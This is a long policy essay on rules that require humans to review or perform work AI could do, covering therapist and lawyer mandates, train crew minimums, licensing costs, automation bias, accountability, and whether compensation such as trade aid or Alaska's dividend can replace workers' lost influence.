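Approval rules differ in how much thought they require. A rule preserves a person's judgement if she has to examine the case herself and could reach a different answer, but not if she can comply by signing whatever the machine produced. Illinois lets AI draft a treatment plan as long as a therapist gives "review and approval", which a hurried therapist could do in seconds. Nevada's therapists must "independently review the accuracy" of notes that AI compiles, which at least implies checking them against something else. California's law on automated dismissals requires corroboration but lets the reviewer find it in the same data.

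Professional bodies also affect what a rule means in practice. NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide from the state's social workers' association, tells members that they can use AI to assist with tasks such as therapy and diagnosis. But state law bars AI from direct care and permits it only for administrative support.

### Making the professional answer for mistakes

Illinois therapists who use AI keep "full responsibility" for what it produces. Such liability gives professionals a reason to check AI output more carefully than the approval rule alone would require, though it doesn't set a minimum amount of human work.

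SB 574, California's law on AI in legal work, relies heavily on liability. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after lawyers and judges had been caught relying on invented citations. In one case, 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's brief were fabricated, and a researcher has counted 1,641 legal decisions involving material that AI made up, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). Senator Thomas Umberg wrote and sponsored the bill himself, and its supporters included the large union SEIU California and a privacy group.

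The central rule of California's SB 574 is that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence", according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The law doesn't define "delegate", as Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) points out. The rule could preserve a great deal of work if letting AI write the first draft of a brief counts as delegating. If only filing the draft unchecked counts, the rule adds little to lawyers' existing duties of competence and diligence.

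A second rule bars citations in court papers unless a responsible lawyer has "personally verified" them. An earlier version said "personally read and verified", according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. Without the word "read", a lawyer could argue that she complied by confirming that a case exists and supports her point, without reading the whole judgment.

The law sets no fixed fine, so courts can impose whatever sanction is enough to deter a repeat violation. Law firms normally share responsibility for what their lawyers file, but clients cannot be fined for their lawyers' unverified citations. A lawyer whose opponent spots a false citation has 21 days to withdraw or correct it before the opponent can ask the court for sanctions. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), which covers an early version of the bill,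 says that the State Bar could also discipline lawyers.

### Fixing the size of a crew

A minimum crew size is the simplest mandate to check, because an inspector only has to count the crew. The US Federal Railroad Administration issued such a rule in 2024. With some exceptions, "each train shall be assigned a minimum of two crewmembers", according to the eCFR's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024).

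Technology cut the average train crew from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). After a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013 and killed 47 people, the FRA proposed a minimum crew size in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 and tried to stop states from setting their own minimums, but another court struck down the withdrawal. When the agency proposed a minimum again, it received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 per cent in favour.

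Six railroads and two trade groups sued, and the court rejected their case by two votes to one in August 2026. In September, the industry asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Civil Penalties Schedules & Guidelines* lists guideline fines of up to $36,400 for breaking rail rules, which is the ordinary legal maximum. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so running one-person trains for a month could cost a railroad over $1 million.

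The rail unions fought for the rule, and BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, also wants Congress to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor on each train. Its president distinguishes between "protecting a number and protecting the qualified professionals who perform the work". The current rule sets only a number, and a railroad can get permission to go below it by showing that a smaller crew would be "as safe or safer". The application must describe any technology that would do the second person's tasks, so the protection will weaken as the technology improves.

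Truck drivers have sought a similar minimum of one person per vehicle. The Teamsters union backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human safety operator in driverless vehicles weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. The legislature passed both bills, but Governor Newsom vetoed them. Unions in other states have continued to propose laws against replacing drivers. Such laws would protect more jobs if they required the operator to ride in the truck, because one person in a control room might monitor ten trucks.

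### One reviewer for the work of six

A rule that requires a licensed person to make a decision can stay in force while most of the jobs it seemed to protect disappear. Suppose an insurer employs 60 doctors, each of whom spends an hour on a request for care and decides eight a day. If AI prepares the files and a doctor needs only 10 minutes to check each one, one doctor can decide 48 requests a day, and 10 doctors can do the work of 60. A licensed doctor still makes every decision, as the law requires, but the insurer no longer needs the other 50 doctors.

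The share of jobs that remains is the review time divided by the old task time, multiplied by the ratio of the new workload to the old. Cheaper reviews might double the number of requests, and the insurer would then need 20 doctors. All 60 would keep their jobs only if requests rose sixfold. But if software approved three-quarters of the original requests and sent doctors only the rest, the insurer would need two or three doctors.

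The insurer could shrink its staff by not replacing doctors who leave, and a law firm could do the same with the junior lawyers who draft briefs. Like the New York printers' job guarantee, the rule would then protect only people already in the profession.

The remaining reviewers might gain some leverage. If the 10 doctors refused to sign, they would hold up as many denials of care as 60 could before, and the insurer could not legally hand the decisions to software. But 10 doctors pay less in dues and cast fewer votes than 60, and the insurer could replace them more easily.

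The table shows how much room each rule leaves for one person to cover more work.

| Work | What a person must do | How one person could cover more |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy sessions in Illinois | Hold the conversation | Very little, apart from faster paperwork |
| Treatment plans in Illinois | Review and approve AI's draft | Approve more drafts each day |
| Refusing care in California | Decide each refusal | Decide faster from files that AI prepares |
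| Court papers in California | Verify every citation | Check more briefs that AI helped to write |
| Freight trains | Put two people on most trains | Run fewer, longer trains |
| Driverless trucks, under the vetoed bills | Ride in each truck | Very little |

### Where regulators have loosened the rules

Some officials have instead loosened these rules. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, without a doctor approving each renewal. The pilot falls under a state scheme that lets officials relax rules for companies testing AI. Renewals are a natural place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug, but they are also among the short, routine tasks that many doctors and pharmacists do each day.

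Los Angeles County's Superior Court is also testing a tool that acts as an AI clerk for judges, and at least nine other states have similar pilots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An earlier version of SB 574 would have required judges to disclose when they or their staff had relied on AI. The final law only directs the body that sets court rules to revisit its guidance.

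Private arbitration has gone further. In 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI Arbitrator" that can decide construction disputes if the parties choose it. The tool was trained on more than 1,500 past decisions, and the association's chief executive said requests for it had flooded in. The association opposed SB 574, which bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The law firm Reed Smith concluded that the bill's early version would have kept the tool out of arbitrations based in California.

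Railways show that one agency can tighten some rules while loosening others. While the government defended two-person crews in court, the railroad CSX was planning fewer human track inspections under a federal waiver, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026). First Coast Railroad has asked to run trains with one person (PRIA, *One-Person Train Crews*, 2026). Legislators have also urged the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to keep its certification requirements for dispatchers and signal workers (Progressive Railroading, *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements*).

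### Who has no shield

Call-centre staff, translators and illustrators mostly have no comparable protection. Licensing makes a rule about AI much easier to write, because a state that licenses therapists has already defined their work, keeps a list of people allowed to do it, and has officials who can investigate complaints. A legislator who wants to keep AI out can add to that system. Nobody needs a licence to draw a book cover or answer a customer's call, so legislators have no existing restriction to extend to AI.

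Legislators also find it easier to defend a rule that prevents obvious harm. A bad therapist or a derailed train can kill people, so lawmakers can cite safety when they require a human, even if the trade's own motive is to keep its jobs. A dull illustration poses no such danger. Translators fall in between, because a mistake in a medical consent form could be dangerous, while one in a hotel brochure is only embarrassing. Some state bills would protect translators from replacement, but a rule based on safety would probably cover hospitals and courts and leave most commercial translation open to machines.

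A legal right to speak to a person could help call-centre staff even though their work requires no licence. It might not save many of their jobs, since AI could handle the easy calls and leave one clerk for the few customers who insisted on a person.

Customers can also avoid these protections by using AI instead of a licensed professional. SB 574 limits what lawyers may delegate to AI, but it doesn't stop a tenant from asking a chatbot to write to her landlord instead of hiring a lawyer.

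## Does shielding occupations from AI serve the wider public?

A rule that reserves work for doctors or lawyers can protect both their incomes and their customers. Economists call the alliances behind such rules "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that supported American restrictions on alcohol. The Baptists had moral reasons, and the bootleggers earned more when legal alcohol was scarce. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) applies the phrase to licensing, where some supporters want to prevent harm and people already in the job want less competition. A trade's selfish reasons for keeping AI out therefore don't settle whether anyone else gains. That depends on the rule's drawbacks, and on whether the person it requires makes the public safer, can be held responsible or restrains the institution they work for.

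### What licensing costs, and who pays

*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026), which draws on surveys from 44 countries, finds that licensed workers earn 6 to 19 per cent more than comparable unlicensed ones. The economics website Econlib reports that licensing raises prices by 3 to 13 per cent and that the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. Licences also protect jobs in a downturn, because an employer cannot legally replace a licensed worker with an unlicensed one. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Job Loss During Recessions?* estimates that they spared workers a rise in unemployment of 0.82 percentage points during the COVID-19 recession and 1.11 points during the Great Recession.

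Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others do not, such as dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. They estimated that licensing an entire occupation raised its wages by 15 per cent and cut the number of people doing it by 29 per cent. They also estimated that it reduced the total value workers and consumers gain from trading the occupation's services by about 12 per cent. Workers bore 70 per cent of that loss and consumers 30 per cent.

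Licensing an occupation raises wages, but workers still lose the most, because the higher pay makes up for only about 60 per cent of the cost of the required training. Some people never enter the occupation. If the law exempts people already in the job, they get the higher wage without the cost of training, which newcomers must bear. Customers pay more but also value the trained workers more, which offsets 80 per cent of the price increase.

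These estimates apply to occupations whose licensing is in dispute, and Kleiner and Soltas call them uninformative about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When they extrapolated to such occupations, they estimated that licensing raised what customers were willing to pay by 50 per cent, enough to make licensing worthwhile. Their method also infers benefits from what customers pay, which assumes that customers judge the service correctly and that it affects nobody else, so it would miss any benefit licensed workers gave to society as a whole.

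Even justified licensing can restrict the supply of workers too much. Between 1980 and 2025 the US population grew by 50 per cent and the number of people over 64 by 140 per cent, but first-year places at medical schools awarding the MD degree grew by only 34 per cent, according to an article by the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, quoted by Conversable Economist. These schools had 2.3 applicants for every place in 2025. The count of places excludes osteopathic schools, which also train physicians. Even so, the United States has only 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

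Unlike an ordinary licence, which keeps out people who want the job, a rule against AI keeps out a machine and may even create openings for newcomers. Customers therefore probably bear more of the cost than they do under a licence, and their loss grows as the machine gets cheaper. If a lawyer charges $900 for a document that AI could produce equally well for $300, a rule that reserves the work for lawyers costs each client $600. If the price of the AI version falls to $50, the rule costs each client $850. Anyone who cannot afford $900 goes without, as many people already do. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems.

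When a rule against AI builds on a licence, people outside the occupation can lose as well. A call-centre worker who loses her job to AI may want to move into a protected occupation, but the licence requirement is a barrier. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that licensing will slow such moves. Some requirements also have little to do with skill. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* notes that the ability to pay a fee is a poor sign of whether someone can do the work safely.

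Even rules that officials defend on safety grounds may do little for the public. Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, compared trips by licensed and unlicensed drivers and found no consistent evidence that licensing improved trips for passengers. After Houston relaxed its rules, new drivers had the same ratings and driving behaviour as those who already held licences. These findings are weaker evidence about medicine, because patients often can't judge a diagnosis, whereas passengers can judge a taxi ride fairly well.

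### Early figures from Utah

There are few estimates of what patients or clients pay for rules against AI, but Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals gives some idea of what mandatory review achieves. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor authorises every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases over the first five months. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two agreed with 97 per cent of all the recommendations.

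For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals, and doctors still doubted about 22 of them after two reviews. It passed the other 280 to a doctor, who considered it overly cautious in about 87. The company plans to check only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase, so doctors would see about two of the 22 doubtful renewals.

That may be acceptable, since the pilot excludes controlled drugs and new prescriptions. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy written after about three months, describes no known serious safety incidents. The cases in which doctors and the AI disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But the doctors who judged the AI worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the state has only begun an independent review. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet,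 so nobody can say how much the doctors' approval adds to patients' expenses or waiting times.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Safety is the most common argument for keeping a person involved. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. It found that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them, and that by assuming they can, the policies give governments a justification for using faulty systems without fixing them. Hindi (2025) quotes Green as saying that reviewers often have "many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

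Laboratory evidence from the same period was also discouraging. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Pairing them helped when the person was the stronger partner and hurt when the AI was. The models in those experiments are now old, but the pattern suggests that rules requiring human review could worsen results as AI becomes the stronger partner in more kinds of work. In a later trial that fits this pattern, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

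Average scores can hide the most important mistakes, so some researchers have tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results.

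| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence is called automation bias. Real mammography systems may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so the experiment doesn't measure how many cancers radiologists would miss in a clinic. But rarer errors could be harder to catch, because reviewers would have more reason to trust the system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another simulated study, involving 223 health professionals, diagnoses were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. It also summarizes other research finding that explanations of the machine's reasoning do not reliably help,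 and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

A randomised trial in cardiology had a better result. Cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, meaning claims that the evidence did not support, in 6.5 per cent of the responses of AMIE, a medical AI system developed by Google. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that the supervising cardiologists usually spotted them and that doctors using the AI made fewer errors overall. One plausible reason is that they could check a claim about a heart scan against the scan report, whereas the mammogram readers had only their own judgement of the same image.

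Human review improves safety when the reviewer has independent evidence, enough time and the skill to disagree. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, so California's verification rule is one of the more promising mandates. A fraud score calculated from dozens of variables is much harder to check. Hospitals could ask radiologists to record their own rating before seeing the AI's, but this would lose most of the time that AI saves.

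### Does a named person improve redress?

Licensed professionals can be held accountable whether or not they are more accurate than AI. A patient who is harmed can question her doctor, complain to a licensing board and sue, and the doctor usually has insurance that can pay. Because doctors can lose their licences, they also have a reason to refuse an employer's demand to cut corners.

But a named person can also absorb blame that belongs to others. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, and a human operator may similarly take the blame for a failure and protect the reputation of the technology and its owners. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors,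 the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Elish argues that the emphasis on pilot error obscured how automation had put them in that position.

Green makes a related argument about government. If an agency buys a flawed system and a caseworker approves its recommendation, officials can blame the caseworker, even though she did not choose the system and may have had only five minutes per case. The person harmed gets an apology from the caseworker, who cannot change the system.

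*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) suggests credentials that would make the holder strictly liable for any AI output she signs, so she would have to pay for harm it caused even if she had been careful. Victims would no longer have to prove negligence. But an employed professional would take the blame for the AI's errors, unless her employer had to pay and she could refuse to sign without losing her job.

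A company can provide redress without a human reviewer if it is legally liable and insured, but some proposals would limit that liability. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, wrote the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) as a model bill for state legislatures. It would protect companies in a trial scheme from some liability if they substantially complied with the scheme's rules. If a company's autonomous system then injured a patient, there could be no responsible doctor and the company could have a legal defence.

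### Can staff protect the public from institutions?

Human staff can also restrain the state, because some will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI appeals to governments partly because, unlike officials, it wouldn't build its own power base or defy authority out of personal conviction.

In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and other commanders went in. His refusal didn't save the protesters, but a government that relies on soldiers must still find enough who will obey. A person who refuses bears a large loss while any benefit goes to everybody else, which is the reverse of free riding.

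Staff who report wrongdoing take similar risks. In 2009 a Texas nurse, Anne Mitchell, sent the state medical board an anonymous letter reporting a doctor's unsafe treatment of patients. The sheriff, a friend of the doctor, traced the letter to her. She lost her job and stood trial for misusing official information, but a jury acquitted her. The doctor later gave up his licence. A licence and a secure contract did not prevent Mitchell's prosecution, but they can make it easier for professionals to take such risks, so the protections that raise prices might also support the public's influence.

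Teachers notice harm in their ordinary work. Jason Baron, Ezra Goldstein and Cullen Wallace found that reports of child maltreatment in Florida were about 27 per cent lower than expected when schools closed in March and April 2020. Such reports mostly protect children from their families rather than from the state, but the drop shows how much can depend on an adult who sees people regularly and has a duty to speak up.

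Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clearer test of whether staff can restrain an institution. From 2015 the government used tax records to claim that people on benefits owed it money. Staff had previously checked such cases with employers, but the new system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so a student who worked only in the summer could seem to have earned money while on benefits. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Colleen Taylor, who worked on debt recovery, warned senior officials in early 2017, but the government continued the scheme until late 2019, when it was facing a court challenge.

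Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and people designed and defended it. Under the old procedure, a caseworker who saw that a debt was wrong could decline to raise it. After automation, staff such as Taylor could report the problem but could not stop the letters. A mandate to keep staff employed protects influence only if it also gives them the authority to stop a decision.

Officials' discretion can also hurt people. In the United States, welfare officials used vague "suitable home" rules to refuse aid to unmarried mothers, many of them Black, and Louisiana removed about 23,000 children from its rolls in 1960. Software that applied consistent criteria might have treated them better. The argument for human staff is strongest where they can act on their own to prevent harm to a claimant but need approval for anything that would cause harm.

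### A benefits caseworker and a conveyancing lawyer

A conveyancing lawyer handles the legal transfer of property between owners, checking who owns a house, whether anyone else has rights over it, and that the money and title change hands correctly. A benefits caseworker decides whether someone qualifies for public support. AI could do much of the paperwork in both jobs, but the public would lose different things in each case.

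| Measure | Benefits caseworker | Conveyancing lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of requiring a person | Taxpayers pay for staff, and claimants wait longer | Buyers and sellers pay directly, in fees and delay |
| Safety | A mistake can leave someone without rent or food; a reviewer can phone the claimant but may not understand a score | A mistake can cost someone a house; records make many errors easy to check |
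| Accountability | Claimants can appeal against the agency, but it may blame the caseworker | The client can sue, and insurance usually pays |
| Influence | Staff can see unfair treatment across many cases and may be able to stop it | Very little, since the lawyer works for one private client |

The main public benefit of using a conveyancer is redress when something goes wrong, which an insured company could also offer. Fraud is the best reason to keep a person involved, because criminals impersonate sellers or persuade buyers to send money to the wrong account. That justifies a human check on identity and payment, but not on every standard form. If AI cut the fee substantially, most buyers would probably be better off.

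The case for shielding caseworkers is stronger. Unlike a dissatisfied home buyer, who can hire another firm, a claimant cannot apply to a different government. The state also has a financial interest in refusing her. Requiring a human decision on each refusal would cost money, and hurried staff might just confirm the software's recommendation. But staff with time and authority could protect claimants where prices and competition would not.

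Existing protection is close to the reverse of this. Lawyers have licences, professional bodies and laws that reserve legal work for them. Caseworkers generally have no licence to build on, though many belong to public-sector unions. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) finds that having a state professional association makes an occupation significantly more likely to be regulated. Rules that spread this way will tend to protect organised occupations, even if the public depends more on others.

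### Keeping the benefit without the rent

When a rule keeps competitors out of an occupation, the people in it can earn extra income, which economists call "rent". Legislators could reduce this rent by letting more people qualify. Parliament did this for conveyancing in England and Wales in 1985, when it ended solicitors' near-monopoly and created licensed conveyancers, who train for property work without qualifying in the whole of law. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* similarly proposes narrow credentials for particular tasks that people perform with AI's help. Plemmons and Timmons, in *Occupational Licensing*, favour voluntary certification where possible, which would let customers choose a certified person without legally barring others from offering the service.

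Regulators could also license medical AI itself. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a system modelled on doctors' licensing, with national examinations, a supervised pilot in place of a residency and a defined scope of practice. Patients would get a safety check without paying for a doctor's time on every case, but they would lose whatever protection came from a doctor's willingness to refuse.

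Mandates can cover particular decisions instead of all of a profession's work, as California's rule restricting AI denials by health insurers does. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, a contributor named Bergman calls that rule a good example for other states. Legislators could extend the idea to benefits. Software could approve claims, but only a person with authority to overrule it could refuse them. That person would not need a professional title, which would keep the job open to newcomers.

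Green would put more of the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm was suitable for the decision and that its human overseers could do what the agency expected of them. The public could then review the agency's case. Under these rules, someone would have had to defend Robodebt's income averaging in advance.

Expiry dates can remove rules that have outlived their purpose. Idaho, Nebraska and Ohio already require periodic reviews of licensing laws. A rule on AI could lapse after a few years unless legislators renewed it on new evidence about errors and prices. Permission to use AI can expire too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set a 12-month term, and the Cicero Institute's bill proposes two-year provisional licences.

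How useful an expiry date is depends on the review that comes with it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. Eleven of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since formed a joint working group with the board, but both doctors and Doctronic have their own interests in the outcome. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review could become occasional as the pilot progressed.

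Reviews would also tend to favour benefits that officials can count. After three years, a welfare agency could report its software's accuracy and the salaries saved, but it would have no comparable figure for the unlawful instructions that caseworkers might one day refuse to carry out. Legislators who value caseworkers' power to refuse would need to state it as a purpose of the rule at the start, so that a good accuracy score alone could not end the rule.

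## Can money make up for lost influence?

When a job disappears, the person who held it loses both an income and some influence, and a society can try to restore either. Compensation makes up for the lost income with cash, retraining or a share in a public wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments. Restoring influence means giving people a say in what happens next, through seats on company boards, rights of consent, collective bargaining or votes on where AI is used. A clerk who loses her job and gets a generous payment can cover her rent, but the payment gives her no say in what employers automate next.

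Unions have often dropped their objections to machinery in return for payment in private deals. Public compensation can also weaken political opposition, even though nobody signs a contract.

### Aid for workers who lost jobs to trade

The United States has tried this with workers harmed by foreign competition. Under its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, the government certified groups of workers who had lost their jobs because of trade, then offered them retraining and income support.

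Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, used the programme's records to test whether such layoffs lost presidents votes. He matched 22,287 applications for aid, covering 2.1 million workers, with layoffs and voting in 3,111 counties, according to a press summary, *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011). Voters punished presidents more for local jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost to other causes. George W. Bush lost about 180,000 votes in 2004 because of the trade-related job losses, or one for every 7.1 jobs. That was only about 0.2 percentage points nationally, according to Good Authority.

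Bush lost less support where the government had certified more of the harmed workers for aid. Certification is an official finding that trade caused the loss, so it makes the loss easier to trace and might have made people angrier. The aid seems to have calmed voters more than the finding angered them. But Margalit compared counties, and counties whose workers won aid may have differed in other ways, such as having unions that were good at filling in applications. In data on individual voters from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections, trade layoffs made people more protectionist but hardly changed how they voted.

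Aid may also change what people ask for. Kim and Pelc, in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, found that counties with a history of successful applications for aid made fewer calls for protection from imports, even after allowing for how badly trade had hit them. That may have been good for the public, since tariffs raise prices. But if workers who received aid after losing their jobs to AI stopped campaigning for limits on surveillance or automated dismissal, the effect would be less welcome, because those rules would also protect people who got no aid.

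The calm may not last, because a government can let the aid lapse. In July 2022, Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped certifying new groups of workers because Congress had not renewed it. *How responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?* (Kim and Pelc, 2020) found that the programme had already responded less well to job losses since the 1990s, and that areas it served poorly swung more towards Donald Trump in 2016.

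### The shifted burden

Kulveit and colleagues' deeper objection to relying on compensation is that it would move the problem from the economy to the state. If AI did most of the work, governments could tax its profits and distribute the revenue. People would then need the government for their income, but they would lose their economic influence over it because it would no longer need their work or taxes.

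A clerk who earns $45,000 and receives $3,000 in public benefits would lose about 6 per cent of her income if the government withdrew the benefits. If she lived entirely on a $30,000 payment from the state, withdrawing it would leave her with no income. She would then have much more reason to avoid annoying officials, even if none ever threatened her.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that public payments or share ownership could keep people comfortable, perhaps richer than they are now, even as they lost influence.

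One common reply is that a secure income frees people to organise, because they can afford to take time off work or fall out with an employer. Another is that a payment to everyone gives everyone a reason to defend it, so a government could not easily cut it. Both can be checked against evidence, but none of it comes from an economy in which AI does most of the work.

### Does money make people more politically active?

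Richer people vote more, but that doesn't show that money is the reason, since they also tend to have more education and more politically active friends. A large randomised trial tested the effect of money alone. Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The research body that ran it, OpenResearch, was started by Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Onello, in *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*

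OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that the extra $12,000 or so a year had no significant effect on voting, party loyalty, opinions on policy, trust in institutions or support for democracy. The researchers' paper, *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, rules out an effect on turnout as large as the usual gap between richer and poorer people.

In interviews, many participants who avoided politics described it as too hostile or felt they lacked the energy or knowledge to take part. One recipient did start going to political events, but she went because of a friend she had met while volunteering at a health clinic. This fits the idea that people become politically active through other people, and a monthly payment doesn't provide those connections.

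Recipients did become slightly warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. OpenResearch suggests this may be because people in a better mood feel better about whoever is in charge. There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, even as a condition for receiving government help. This counts somewhat against the idea that people who receive an unconditional income will defend it.

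The trial is a limited guide to a national scheme, because the money was a temporary supplement, recipients were scattered among neighbours who got nothing, and no election could extend or end the payments. Public payments do seem to affect voting. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?* (Loeffler, 2023) found that turnout rose after the payments began. *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2025) used changes in the dividend's size and found that a 10 per cent increase, about $190, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among young and poor people.

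Alaska's $190 may do more for turnout than a charity's $12,000 a year because it arrives about a month before election day and voters know which government sends it. OpenResearch suspects that people respond politically to public money because they credit or blame a government for it. Hamel's New Deal comparison, in which directly paid public jobs won votes and subsidised private jobs did not, is consistent with this. If that explanation is right, an income from the state gives people a reason to watch the state, which supports the second reply more than the first. Turnout is also only a small part of organising, since voting takes an hour or so and running a campaign can take years.

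### Did Alaskans defend their dividend?

Alaska is the best test of whether people will defend a payment that everyone receives, because a governor designed its payment for that purpose. Voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil wealth. Governor Jay Hammond believed that if every resident received a share of the earnings, they would stop his successors from raiding the fund. CGD, a think tank that had proposed similar payments for other oil-producing countries, judged in *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016) that his prediction had held for 34 years. In 1999, for example, about 83 per cent of voters rejected an advisory proposal to use part of the fund to balance the state's budget, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*.

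The defence failed in 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed. The legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed all but $695.65 million. According to the court's account in *Wielechowski v. State*, legislators met the next month but did not vote to override him, so eligible residents got $1,022 each. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that lawmakers could ignore the dividend formula because it was not in the state constitution, News From The States reports.

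Since then, politicians have chosen the amount each year. In 2025 they paid $1,000 per person, when the old formula would have given about $3,800 (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*). In 2026 they paid another $1,000, plus $200 to help with energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The governor had proposed $3,650 in his budget, so a family of four received $9,800 less than it would have under his plan.

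The dividend formula has not come back, even though that loss is large, easy to trace and arrives on a known date, which should have helped Alaskans resist it. One likely reason is that a full dividend would also hurt them. *Dunleavy's budget has a $3,650 PFD. The House's is $0* (Sabbatini, 2026) reports that it would have left a deficit of $1.5 billion in a budget of about $14 billion. Legislators who rejected it could cite the need to fund schools and protect the state's savings. In a 2017 survey described in Quartz's *Alaska shows even people in the most conservative states prefer a basic income to lower taxes*, Alaskans said they would pay taxes to keep the dividend system, but the state still has no income tax.

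The constituency does seem to have kept the dividend from being abolished. When a state House committee set the payment at $0 in a first draft of the 2026 budget, residents protested, even though the committee's leaders had always intended to pay something. Chilkat Valley News also found that since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

But people who organise around a cheque may neglect their other interests. Brown University's *What if we just give people money?* describes how Mike Dunleavy, who became governor of Alaska in 2018, made a bigger dividend the central issue of his campaign. The state then cut its ferry system by 31 per cent and took $130 million from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Many of the people who wanted a larger dividend presumably used those services too.

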